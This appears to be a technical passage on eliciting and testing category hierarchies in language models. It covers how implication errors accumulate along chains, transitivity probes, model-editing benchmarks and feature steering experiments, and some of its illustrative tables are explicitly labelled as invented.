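Later work moved to chat models, which can answer general questions directly. Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi (2024) asked yes-or-no questions in a formal notation that resembles English. *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models* (Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues, 2025), a fuller study, also asked questions in plain English, for example whether algae can be considered a subcategory of plants. The statements to be learned are somewhat richer than implications and include ones like "a carnivore is an animal that eats some meat".

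Random samples again replaced the equivalence queries, but a different formula set their number. If there are N possible terminologies, then with probability at least 1 − δ, ln(N/δ)/ε samples will expose every terminology that is wrong about more than a share ε of statements. The vocabulary about animals allows 6,936 statements of the permitted forms and the original terminology contains 12, so Magnini and colleagues set N to 6,936^12. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, this gives 542 samples.

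An ε of 0.2 is very lenient here. The published accuracy figures imply that only about 6 per cent of the possible statements about animals are true. An empty terminology, which treats every statement as false, would therefore be wrong on about 6 per cent of them, well within the 20 per cent allowed.

Magnini and colleagues compared their learned terminologies with five small ones written by people. Precision here is the share of derived statements that the original also implies, and recall is the share of the original's statements that the learned version implies.

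| Teacher | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mixtral, 47B | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| program answering from the original | 1.00 | 0.91 |

With a perfect teacher, the learner derived nothing false and missed about a tenth of the statements, so most of the shortfall comes from the models' answers. Some models tended to answer "True" to any long question, which raises recall but greatly lowers precision. With a simple prompt, the average F1 score was 0.51 for plain English and 0.26 for the formal notation. The models were small open ones from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

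Comparing the learned statements with human terminologies measures the models' knowledge, not how well the statements describe the models. For example, Mistral's answers produced the statement that carnivores are mammals, which is false but may be true of the model's own categories. Checking this would require asking Mistral to classify individual carnivores.

The study's treatment of contradictions also doesn't suit that purpose. When a model accepted several statements but rejected one that follows from them, Magnini and colleagues counted the rejected statement as true. They also stored the first answer to each question and reused it, which hides any later change in the model's answers. Both choices make sense for building a usable terminology, but a test of the model's own hierarchy should record the rejections, because each marks a place where the model accepts the premises of an argument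 but not its conclusion.

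## How errors accumulate when implications are chained

If a model accepts two statements and rejects a third that follows from them, at least one of its answers is wrong. But when rules have exceptions, two rules can each hold for 95 per cent of the inputs they apply to while the rule derived from them holds for none, even if every answer and count is correct.

This matters because nearly all the implications in a hierarchy are derived from others. The four implications in the canonical basis of the six-row animal table generate 414 implications whose conclusion adds something to the premise. The other 410 must hold if the four hold exactly, but if the four have exceptions, some of the 410 may fail badly, and testing the four won't reveal which.

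### Violation shares add up

Take the rules a → b and b → c, from which a → c follows. An input with a but not c either lacks b or has it. If it lacks b, it breaks a → b, and if it has b, it breaks b → c. Therefore

share(a, not c) ≤ share(a, not b) + share(b, not c)

where each share is a fraction of all inputs. Dividing by P(a), the share of inputs with a, turns this into a statement about violation rates:

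rate(a → c) ≤ rate(a → b) + rate(b → c) × P(b)/P(a)

The last factor, P(b)/P(a), can be large. Suppose the model labels 5 per cent of inputs "bird" and 0.1 per cent "penguin", so the factor is 50. If penguin → bird and bird → animal each have a violation rate of 1 per cent, the bound for penguin → animal is 1 + 50 × 1 = 51 per cent. If the two categories were equally common, it would be 2 per cent. If birds were a hundred times as common as penguins, it would be 101 per cent, which is uninformative because a violation rate can't exceed 100 per cent. The bound is therefore useful for a narrow category under a much broader one only if the broad category's rule has almost no exceptions.

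The worst case can occur. Suppose the model labels 20 pictures "penguin" and also labels 19 of them "bird". It labels 1,000 pictures "bird" in total, and 981 of those also get "flies". The 19 that don't are the penguins labelled "bird", and the twentieth penguin doesn't get "flies" either.

| Rule | Premise cases | Violations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| penguin → bird | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| bird → flies | 1,000 | 19 | 98.1% |
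| penguin → flies | 20 | 20 | 0% |

Both listed rules would still reach 95 per cent if another 31 birds lacked "flies". The bound for the derived rule is 5 + 50 × 1.9 = 100 per cent, which equals its violation rate, so these numbers alone cannot give a tighter bound. A random sample of 300 birds would contain about six penguins, too few to cast doubt on bird → flies at a tolerance of 5 per cent.

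### What multiplying the confidences assumes

A common estimate multiplies the confidences along the chain. Ten links at 95 per cent give 0.95^10, or about 0.60, which looks like a gradual and predictable loss. For two links, the exact relation is

P(b and c | a) = P(b | a) × P(c | a and b)

The estimate replaces P(c | a and b) with P(c | b). In the example, this assumes that penguins fly as often as other birds. This is a poor assumption for a hierarchy of categories, where a subcategory often has its own name because its members differ from the rest.

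The product of the links' confidences is a safe lower limit for the whole chain if the tester measures each link only on inputs that have all the earlier attributes. In *Redundancy, Deduction Schemes, and Minimum-Size Bases for Association Rules*, Balcázar (2010) notes that if A → B and A + B → C both have a confidence of at least γ, the confidence of A → C is at least γ². It may be higher because inputs with A but not B can still have C. Nothing follows about A → C if the second link is B → C, measured on all inputs with B.

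But measuring A + B → C takes inputs with A, and anyone who has those can check C on them directly. Testing the links more thoroughly doesn't remove the need for inputs with A. Suppose a tester wants to show that penguin → animal fails less than 1 per cent of the time, with birds again 50 times as common as penguins. They could do this by showing that penguin → bird fails less than 0.5 per cent of the time and bird → animal less than 0.01 per cent. That takes 598 penguins and 29,956 birds without a violation, even before any correction for running two tests. The direct test takes 299 penguins. A random sample of 29,956 birds would contain about 600 penguins anyway, so testing the links works only because the bird sample already includes enough penguins for the direct test.

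### Joined premises and the whole list

Shares can also be added when a rule has several attributes in its premise. In the animal table, flies + lays eggs → bird follows from two rules, lays eggs → animal and animal + flies + lays eggs → bird, feathers. A flying egg-layer that isn't a bird breaks the first rule if it isn't an animal and the second if it is.

Joining premises narrows the category, which loosens the bound. Suppose 30 per cent of inputs lay eggs and 2 per cent both lay eggs and fly. If lays eggs → animal has a violation rate of 0.5 per cent, its exceptions could make up to 7.5 per cent of the flying egg-layers. This would happen if the exceptions were all flying insects like the mosquito, which the invented model doesn't count as an animal.

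A rule also loses confidence when its conclusion has several attributes. If 95 per cent of birds have feathers and 95 per cent lay eggs, Balcázar's bound guarantees only that at least 90 per cent (2 × 0.95 − 1) do both. With a third attribute at 95 per cent, the guarantee drops to 85 per cent. Since the canonical basis collects everything that follows from a premise into one conclusion, checking each attribute separately can overstate the rule's confidence.

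In his work on the logic of probability, the philosopher Ernest Adams defined the uncertainty of a statement as one minus its probability. He showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This *uncertainty sum* applies here if we read a → b as "a randomly drawn input lacks a or has b". The uncertainty of that statement is the violation share. A rule that a derivation uses several times counts only once in the sum.

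Let V be the share of inputs that break at least one rule on the whole list. An input that breaks none of the listed rules can't break a rule derived from them. So every derived rule has a violation share of at most V, and a violation rate of at most V divided by its premise support.

V is at least as large as the largest violation share on the list and at most the sum of them all. Where it falls depends on whether the exceptions coincide. Suppose 141 rules each have a violation share of 0.1 per cent, and consider a derived rule whose premise holds for 20 per cent of inputs:

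| Exceptions to the 141 rules | V | Bound for the derived rule's violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| all on the same inputs | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| all on different inputs | 14.1% | 70.5% |

If the violations are concentrated in the same few inputs, the whole hierarchy, including the derived rules, holds for 99.9 per cent of inputs. The exceptions may all belong to one odd group, such as toy animals. If the violations are scattered, about one input in seven violates at least one rule. Each rule's violation rate is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell them apart from a report that lists only those rates.

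V is easy to measure with complete rows from random inputs. If none of 10,000 rows breaks any rule, V is below 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Every derived rule whose premise holds on at least 3 per cent of inputs then has a violation rate below 1 per cent. These bounds need no correction for multiple testing, because they all follow from the single estimate of V.

However, V is very sensitive to recording errors. With 25 attributes and an independent error rate of 2 per cent per answer, about 40 per cent of rows contain at least one wrong cell. Taking the majority of three answers reduces this to about 3 per cent, still a hundred times the limit of 0.03 per cent. Some wrong cells break no rule, but enough do to make repeated questioning necessary.

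### Deductions that survive exceptions

Researchers have worked out which conclusions can safely be drawn from rules that have exceptions. Michael Luxenburger studied such rules in formal contexts in the early 1990s and called them *partial implications*. His basis consists of the exact implications and a set of partial ones that link neighbouring concepts in the lattice, each with its confidence. In the six-row animal table, animal → lays eggs has a confidence of 3/4, and animal + lays eggs → bird, feathers has a confidence of 2/3. Their product is 1/2, which matches the table, where two of the four animals lay eggs, are birds and have feathers.

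Multiplying the confidences gives the exact answer here because each premise contains everything earlier in the chain. This requires exact confidences from a complete table, along with the table's lattice. A tester with held-out inputs has only estimates, and noise can create many extra concepts and therefore many extra rules.

Balcázar assumes less. Given only that a rule reaches some confidence γ, he asks which other rules must reach γ in every possible table. Three steps are always allowed:

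- dropping attributes from the conclusion;
- copying attributes from the premise into the conclusion;
- moving attributes from the conclusion into the premise.

If bird → animal + feathers holds with 95 per cent confidence, then so do bird → animal and bird + feathers → animal. But bird + swims → animal may have a confidence of zero, because "swims" wasn't in the conclusion and the swimming birds may all be among the exceptions. Adding a condition to the premise never invalidates an exact implication, but it can make a partial one fail, as it did in the penguin example.

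Balcázar proves that these steps yield every non-trivial rule that a single partial rule guarantees. For any other non-trivial rule, there is a table where the partial rule has a confidence close to 1 and the other rule has a confidence close to 0. So allowing the derived rule a slightly lower confidence doesn't make any more deductions safe. He also constructs the smallest possible list of rules from which all the rules above a given confidence follow by these steps.

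Exact rules can limit the error in a chain, but their position matters. If 95 per cent of penguins are birds and all birds are animals, then at least 95 per cent of penguins are animals. If all penguins are birds and 95 per cent of birds fly, there may still be no penguins that fly. In the formula for rates, the term with P(b)/P(a) disappears only if the second link is exact. Rules with broad premises, near the top of the hierarchy, therefore need to have the fewest exceptions.

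A held-out test can't show that a rule is exact, though. If a thousand birds include no violation of bird → animal, the violation rate could still be 0.3 per cent, and with the factor of 50, that would be 15 per cent of penguins. The exact implications in Balcázar's theory are facts about a given table, so a tester can rely on them only for the rows in that table.

*Relative Entailment Among Probabilistic Implications* (Atserias, Balcázar and Piceno, 2015) extends the theory to any number of partial rules. For a confidence threshold γ, each possible row has a weight for each rule: 1 − γ if the row satisfies both premise and conclusion, −γ if it breaks the rule, and 0 if the premise doesn't hold. A rule has confidence of at least γ in a table exactly when the weights of the table's rows for that rule add up to zero or more.

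A set of rules then guarantees another rule if and only if each given rule can be assigned a non-negative multiplier so that, for every possible row, the multiplied weights add up to no more than the new rule's weight. Standard software can solve this linear-programming problem for small sets of attributes.

For penguin → bird and bird → flies, two rows show that no multipliers work:

- The row {bird, flies} has weight 1 − γ for bird → flies and 0 for the other rules, including the derived one. The multiplier for bird → flies must therefore be 0.
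- The row {penguin, bird} has weight 1 − γ for penguin → bird and −γ for penguin → flies. The multiplier for penguin → bird, times a positive number, would have to be at most −γ, which is impossible.

The row {bird, flies} stands for ordinary flying birds. Adding more copies of this row to the table can bring the confidence of bird → flies as close to 1 as one likes, but the implication still fails for penguins.

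Occasionally two partial rules guarantee a third without any loss. Atserias and colleagues give an example from the passenger data of the Titanic, with a threshold of 0.54. The rules first class → survived, adult and first class → male, adult together guarantee first class + male + survived → adult, also at 0.54. A boy who travelled first class and survived is an exception to both known rules, so out of 100 first-class passengers there could be at most 46 such boys. If there were 46, neither rule could have any other exceptions, and the remaining 54 passengers would have to be adult men who survived.

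This works for any threshold of at least one half. Below 1/k, a set of k partial rules guarantees nothing that one of them doesn't guarantee alone. At (k − 1)/k or above, comparing the attribute sets in the rules is enough to decide whether they together guarantee another rule. At a threshold of 0.95, this covers up to 20 rules. But Atserias and colleagues write that such cases seem to be extremely uncommon in real data. For most derived rules in a hierarchy with exceptions, the theory gives no guarantee, so the tester has to measure how often they hold.

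### How a few wrong cells damage many implications

A single wrong cell in the table can also affect several rules. If the six-row table lacks the penguin's cross for "animal", the penguin becomes a counterexample to three of the four implications in the canonical basis, those with the premises "bird", "feathers" and "lays eggs". The table also yields a new false rule, that any animal with the other attributes of a bird flies, because the eagle is now the only row marked "animal" that has those attributes.

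One can compare the damage to the crosses and the implications by calculating an F1 score for each, counting rules as Borchmann and colleagues did in 2017. The damaged table has 13 of the 14 original crosses and no false ones, so its F1 for crosses is 0.96. Its canonical basis has four implications, three of which are true of the original table, but only one of the original four follows from this basis. For implications, precision is therefore 0.75, recall is 0.25, and F1 is 0.38.

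Yang and Lee reported both kinds of score for their small language models, which answered questions about rare diseases using retrieved texts. Their relation F1 compares the crosses with a curated table, and their implication F1 is based on closures, as in the calculation above. In runs that started from ten symptoms, relation F1 ranged from 0.29 to 0.52 and implication F1 from 0.22 to 0.30. Yang and Lee attribute the lower implication scores to the stricter evaluation, in which one missed or extra cross can change several implication judgements.

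The penguin example shows that this mechanism is real. But their other runs don't always follow the same pattern:

| Oracle and setting | Relation F1 | Implication F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 10 initial symptoms | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 10 initial symptoms | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 10 initial symptoms | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 20 initial symptoms | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 20 initial symptoms | 0.47 | 0.25 |
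| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 20 initial symptoms | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini without retrieved texts | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o without retrieved texts | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini judging every pair in the curated table | 0.31 | 0.51 |

In three of the nine runs, the implications scored higher than the crosses. In the last run, GPT-4o-mini judged all 19,520 pairs of disease and symptom. Only 22 per cent of its crosses were correct, but 91 per cent of the resulting implications were correct. One likely reason is that, as with the zoo table, any conclusion about a combination of symptoms that never occurs in the curated table counts as correct. Only 7 per cent of that table's cells have a cross, so many combinations never occur.

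The gap between the two scores depends on which premises the learned list contains and how many of them match at least one real row, so it can't measure how errors accumulate. For a hierarchy of a model's categories, it is more informative to count violations of each derived rule among inputs that satisfy its premise.

### Transitivity in language models

Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested whether BERT-base's own answers respect chains of implications. They used triples of noun meanings from WordNet, a database that arranges English word senses in a hierarchy. For example, a humanoid is an automaton and an automaton is an artefact, so a humanoid is an artefact.

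BERT turned each word, in an example sentence, into a vector. Lin and Ng joined the two vectors of a pair, searched a training set for the most similar pair, and copied its label, "is-a" or "not is-a". Over three training sets, this method classified 72.6 per cent of all test pairs correctly. The results for the 666 test triples, in which every is-a statement is true, were as follows:

| Statement | Classified as is-a |
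|---|---|
| A is a B | 63.1% |
| B is a C | 66.3% |
| A is a C | 66.2% |
| A is a C, when the method accepted both links | 82.4% |

So the method rejected the derived statement in 17.6 per cent of the cases where it had accepted both links. It was more likely to accept the derived statement when it had accepted the links, but this needn't mean it had learned transitivity. The vector for A and C shares one half with the vector for A and B and the other half with the vector for B and C, so the three vectors will often have nearest neighbours with the same label.

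Distance in the hierarchy made little difference to the acceptance rate. The method accepted 65.8 per cent of is-a pairs one step apart and 58.3 per cent of those six steps apart, although there were only 40 of the latter. If errors had multiplied along the chain, the rate would have fallen to about 8 per cent at six steps. The method avoided this because it tested each pair directly, without going through the steps in between.

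Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, criticise this study and a similar one for training classifiers on direct and indirect pairs together, which makes transitivity comparatively easy to learn. A stricter test would train only on direct pairs, so that any success on indirect pairs has to come from the language model's vectors. Cao and colleagues studied six relations between words in language models that predict the next word, models that fill in blanks, and diffusion models. They found that the vectors reflected the properties of asymmetric relations, such as is-a, only moderately well, though better than those of symmetric relations, such as synonymy.

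These studies look for a general relation between two words in the model's vectors, but a tester can also ask the model whether the general statements are true. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but denied that a sparrow has feet. Such answers can't all describe the model's rows. If every input it labels "sparrow" also got "bird", and every input it labels "bird" also got "has feet", then every input labelled "sparrow" would also get "has feet". The contradiction gives the tester a reason to check the rows for sparrows, though it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

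Newer benchmarks suggest ways to do this systematically. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) starts with a question about a specific category and replaces the category with each of the broader ones above it. It pairs each version with four questions that substitute a wrong category, which exposes a model that answers "yes" to everything. The same substitution can test a hierarchy. If the model identifies a penguin in a picture, one can ask whether the picture contains a bird, an animal and a living thing, and also ask about a few categories that the hierarchy doesn't imply.

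*DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning about categories with exceptions. Its puzzles arrange categories in chains or branching trees of adjustable depth, and some nodes block the inheritance of a property, as "penguin" blocks "flies". After each new piece of information, the model must answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" about a particular case. A block affects only its own node, not that node's siblings or cousins, so the model must track which path matters. Success on these puzzles would show that a model can reason with exceptions stated in the prompt, but only its answers about penguins can show whether its own labels for them break the hierarchy.

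### Testing derived implications directly

The bounds help to decide which derived rules need their own test. Suppose a list contains the four rules emperor penguin → penguin, penguin → bird, bird → animal and animal → breathes, with violation rates of 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 per cent. All four are well within a tolerance of 1 per cent. If animals make up 20 per cent of inputs, the derived rules have these bounds:

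| Derived rule | Inputs with the premise | Sum of violation shares | Bound for the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird → breathes | 5% | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| emperor penguin → bird | 0.01% | 0.00055% | 5.5% |
| penguin → animal | 0.1% | 0.0105% | 10.5% |
| penguin → breathes | 0.1% | 0.0305% | 30.5% |
| emperor penguin → breathes | 0.01% | 0.03055% | none |

Only bird → breathes is safe to accept without a separate test. The others may well hold too, but the listed rules provide no evidence that they do. In a real test, the bounds should be calculated from the upper limits for the violation rates, which makes the bounds even looser. Testing should start with the longest chains and the narrowest premises, here the chain from "emperor penguin" to "breathes".

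The tester can test everything a premise implies at once, instead of testing each step of such a chain separately. The closure of "emperor penguin" is penguin, bird, animal and breathes, and an input that lacks any of these counts as a violation. If 299 emperor penguins have all four attributes, every derived rule with that premise has a violation rate below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. With 25 attributes, this takes 25 tests instead of up to 600 for all the pairs. Premises with several attributes need further tests, starting with the rarest combinations for which the tester can find enough inputs. The correction for multiple testing has to include all of these tests.

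The violations also help locate the faulty rule, because an input that breaks a derived rule must break at least one of the listed rules it was derived from. Suppose 12 of 299 emperor penguins lack "breathes", and 11 of the 12 have "bird" but not "animal". Then the main problem is bird → animal, whose average over all birds had hidden these exceptions among penguins.

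## Interventions on inputs and internal features

Counting violations shows which attributes occur together in a model's answers, but not whether one depends on the other. Suppose an image classifier gives the label "outdoors" to every photograph it labels "bird". The rule bird → outdoors then has no violations, perhaps only because people mostly photograph birds outdoors. The classifier may base "bird" on the beak and "outdoors" on the sky, with neither label affecting the other. To find out whether one label depends on the other, a tester has to intervene by changing either the picture or the classifier's internal state.

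The difference matters when conditions change. If someone later uses the classifier with indoor cameras, bird → outdoors will fail for every caged parrot. Anyone who retrains the model, or edits what it has learned about one category, also needs to know which other answers will change. The difference doesn't matter for describing the model's answers to photographs from the same source, because an implication is only a claim about which rows occur.

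Changing an input can refute an implication, whereas changing an internal state can refute only an explanation of why the implication holds. A photograph of a parrot in a kitchen is still an input, so if the model labels it "bird" but not "outdoors", it is a counterexample to "bird implies outdoors". An altered internal state may be one that no input produces, so it doesn't add a row to the table.

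### Paired edits

To test an implication a → b, a tester can add a to an input that has neither attribute and check whether the model then assigns b. The tester can also remove the evidence for b from an input that has both attributes and check whether the model stops assigning a.

Take bird → animal, with short descriptions as inputs. The first kind of edit might change "a small grey thing on the shelf" to "a small grey thing with a beak on the shelf". The second might change "a grey parrot on a perch" to "a grey porcelain parrot on a perch". The second edit has four possible results:

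| "bird" afterwards | "animal" afterwards | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | the model withdrew the premise, as the rule requires |
| yes | no | counterexample |
| yes | yes | the edit didn't remove "animal", so it tested nothing |
| no | yes | compatible with the rule, but the edit removed the wrong attribute |

Any change to an input can tip a borderline answer, so each edit needs a control of similar length and oddity, such as "with a handle" for "with a beak". Here are invented results for 200 descriptions that had neither attribute at the start:

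| Edit | Bird and animal | Bird only | Animal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds a beak | 156 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| adds a handle | 0 | 0 | 12 | 188 |

Adding a beak led the model to apply "animal" to 166 of the 200 descriptions, compared with 12 for a handle, a difference of 77 percentage points. With the beak, the model applied "bird" to 160 descriptions, and 4 of these broke the rule that a bird is an animal. But it also applied "animal" to 10 of the 40 descriptions it didn't label "bird". That is 25 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the handle. This suggests that the model treats a beak as direct evidence for "animal", so the experiment doesn't show that "animal" depends on "bird".

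With fewer descriptions, the tester can compare the two edits using only the pairs where just one of them produced "animal". If the edits were equally effective, each would produce "animal" in about half of these pairs. In a set of 20 such pairs, the beak edit would produce it in 15 or more only 2.1 per cent of the time.

Many edits change more than they are meant to. Calling the parrot "porcelain" makes it inanimate, but also stops it from flying, eating and breathing, and any of these changes might be why the model withdraws "bird". The tester should therefore ask about every attribute before and after the edit, and use several edits with different side effects, such as a cartoon parrot, which still flies and eats, and a parrot-shaped kettle, which does neither. If the model withdraws "bird" whenever it withdraws "animal", whatever else changes, a side effect is a less likely explanation.

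Unnatural edits are harder to interpret. If someone pastes a beak onto a photograph of a chair, the model's answer may reflect how it handles strange pictures rather than how its categories are related. Pasting a handle onto the same chair instead, and comparing the two answers, partly controls for this.

### Invented names and properties

The tester can tell a language model that a dax is a kind of bird, without supplying evidence such as a beak, and ask whether a dax is an animal. The tester has to invent the name because the model might have memorised that sparrows, for example, are animals. Another option is to keep the familiar categories and invent the property.

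Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, took the second approach. Their prompt stated that one category is "daxable" and asked whether another is too. If birds are daxable, robins should be too, but chairs shouldn't. They used 2,016 pairs in which the second category belongs to the first, such as bird and robin, and 2,016 in which it doesn't. Half of the unrelated pairs were as similar as possible and half as dissimilar as possible, so that a model couldn't succeed by judging similarity alone.

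The experiment used two measures of similarity, one from the vectors of another language model and the other from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. By the second measure, a bee (0.92) is more similar to the category "bird" than a penguin is (0.82).

The four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered 84 to 90 per cent of the questions correctly on the first measure and 79 to 85 per cent on the second. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When the question was about a different invented property from the one stated in the prompt, the models preferred "No" in 83 to 98 per cent of cases, so their answers didn't depend only on whether the nouns were related.

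Similarity also correlated with the probability of "Yes", at 0.26 to 0.42 for the first measure and 0.59 to 0.68 for the second. Part of this correlation would appear even in a model that followed the categories perfectly, because members of a category tend to resemble it, so the averages for separate groups are more informative. Among true members, the probability of "Yes" was mostly above one half, and it was higher for the more similar ones. For non-members it seldom exceeded one half, even when they were similar.

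If the models relied only on the rule penguin → bird, they would extend a new property of birds to penguins as reliably as to eagles. The experiment suggests that rules about atypical members are the most likely to fail, so a tester with a limited budget should check those first. Because the questions were about whole categories, the results don't show how the models would label individual penguins.

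### Moving a thing to another category

*Model editing* changes what a trained model outputs about a particular fact. If someone edits a model to treat a cobra as a kind of dog, and the model derives "barks" from "dog", it should now answer that a cobra barks.

In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) built a test of this kind with 976 edits, covering 164 subjects (such as "cobra"), 41 categories and 183 properties. They applied three methods to Llama-2 7B. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the new statement. ROME (rank-one model editing) makes a targeted change to the model's weights. The third method puts a sentence such as "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog" before the question and leaves the weights unchanged. None of the methods used any information about the properties.

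The questions were multiple choice, and random guessing would be right about 25 per cent of the time. *Consistency* is the share of correct answers about properties that should change with the category. *Invariance* is the share of correct answers about properties that the old and new categories have in common.

| Method | Edit succeeded | Consistency | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
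| fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| ROME | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| sentence in the prompt | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| people given the same sentence | – | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning almost always changed the stated category, but the model's answers about properties were no better than chance. ROME did better, with an overall consistency of 0.43, although 22 per cent of its edits failed. If consistency stayed at the unedited model's 0.14 where edits failed, it was about 0.51 where they succeeded (0.78 × 0.51 + 0.22 × 0.14 ≈ 0.43). The unedited model answered questions about shared properties correctly 78 per cent of the time, so a realistic ceiling for consistency is probably closer to 0.78 than to 1, and all three methods fall well short of it.

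One explanation is that the model stored many properties with the individual subjects rather than deriving them from the category. Rules such as dog → barks could then hold for every ordinary dog without applying to a subject newly assigned to the category. Another explanation is that the edits changed the answer to one question, "What type of thing is a cobra?", without changing how the model categorises cobras. High success with low consistency fits both explanations. Powell and colleagues found slightly higher consistency for rare subjects than for common ones (0.45 and 0.40 with ROME). This may mean that subjects with more stored facts are harder to recategorise, but the difference is small.

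To test an elicited hierarchy in the same way, one would replace the list of properties with the conclusions of the hierarchy's rules. Powell and colleagues chose properties that people associate with each category, and the model's rules may differ.

### What an implication predicts about features

Interventions can also change the model's internal state. At a given layer, the model computes a list of numbers, the vector h. A *feature* here is a direction in the space of such vectors, represented by a vector v of length 1. *Steering* raises the feature by replacing h with h + αv, where α is the size of the increase. *Ablation* suppresses it, for instance by replacing h with h − (h·v)v, which removes the part of h that lies along v.

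If a → b reflects how the model's features are related, the predictions are asymmetric:

- Raising a's feature should raise the outputs for b.
- Suppressing b's feature should lower the outputs for a.
- Raising b's feature should not by itself produce a.

If raising either feature raises the other's outputs, the two attributes are associated, but this is not evidence that one includes the other. Suppression is the weakest of the three tests. If the model computes "bird" at an early layer and derives "animal" from it later, blocking "animal" can't undo "bird". Suppressing "animal" can be expected to suppress "bird" only if "animal" is a component of "bird" or the model computes "animal" first.

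A large enough push in any direction will disturb the output, so each experiment needs pushes of the same size in random directions as controls. If the "bird" direction were no different from a random one, pushing along it would have a larger effect on "animal" than all of 19 random pushes only 1 time in 20. Directions for unrelated categories, such as "vehicle", are a stricter control, because a random direction may have little connection with anything the model uses.

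The tester should also vary the size of the push. These invented results show how many of 100 inputs, none of them initially a bird or an animal, get each label afterwards:

| Size of push | Raising "bird": bird / animal | Raising "animal": bird / animal | Random direction: bird / animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 / 12 | 1 / 20 | 0 / 1 |
| 4 | 55 / 58 | 3 / 70 | 1 / 2 |
| 8 | 90 / 61 | 26 / 88 | 24 / 31 |

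The first two sizes show the predicted asymmetry. At size 4, raising "bird" produces 58 animals, while raising "animal" produces only 3 birds. At size 8, even random pushes produce birds, so the 26 birds in the middle column aren't evidence that "animal" implies "bird". A tester who tried only the largest size would have concluded that the two features were merely associated. Knowing how large a feature gets on real inputs also helps, since a push far beyond that range may cause behaviour that never occurs naturally.

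Off-target effects also need measuring. If pushing activations along the "bird" direction also makes the model answer "yes" to "is a vehicle" and "is a number", the push has probably made "yes" more likely whatever the question. Questions where the expected answer is "no" expose this, and so do questions worded so that "no" means the attribute is present.

### The geometry of broader and narrower categories

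*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature in a way that limits off-target effects. A vector for "animal" must make animal words more likely as the next word without changing the relative odds of narrower categories such as mammals and birds.

This requirement has geometric consequences. At the model's last layer, adding a vector ℓ changes the log odds of word y₁ against word y₀ by

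ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

where g(y) is the vector the model uses to score word y, after a standardising transformation. For the odds between any two animals to stay the same, all animal words must have the same product with the "animal" vector. Park and colleagues prove that the "animal" vector is then at right angles to the difference between "bird" and "mammal", and also to the difference between "bird" and "animal". In other words, the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement, so "animal" is an ingredient of "bird" in just the sense that the suppression test needs.

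They estimated vectors for 593 noun categories from WordNet in the model Gemma-2B and reported the effect of adding three of them. The table gives the average change in log odds over pairs of words, with the standard deviation:

| Vector added | Change in the same contrast | Narrower contrast | Change there |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
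| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 168. The effect on mammals against reptiles averages close to zero, but it is larger for individual pairs. A shift of one standard deviation, 1.22, multiplies or divides a pair's odds by about 3.4.

Two of the earlier checks are uninformative here. The formula contains no term for the input, and its result is proportional to the length of ℓ, so the dose–response curve for the log odds is a straight line in every context. The first prediction for bird → animal also holds automatically. Park and colleagues define categories as sets of output words, and WordNet's bird words are all animal words, so anything that makes bird words more likely without favouring non-animal words also makes animal words more likely.

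The third prediction needs rewording for output words. Suppose the next word is a bird with probability 0.1, another animal with probability 0.3 and something else with probability 0.6. If a push on "animal" triples the weight of every animal word, the weights become 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. Dividing by their total of 1.8 raises the probability of a bird to 0.17, but birds still make up a quarter of the animals. The test should therefore check the share of birds among animals. For yes-or-no answers about inputs, the third prediction needs no change.

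### Right angles that mean little

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, reports that much the same right angles appear for nonsensical categories made of random objects. They also appear between joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, and in a model with untrained output vectors.

Part of the reason is the number of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, so almost any two are nearly perpendicular. The standardising transformation adds to this by pushing the word vectors apart. In the critique's extreme case, six words a to f have mutually perpendicular vectors, and someone declares that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a alone is a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors,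 which have length 1, then

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The made-up hierarchy has the right angle that the theorem requires, although the model has never used either category.

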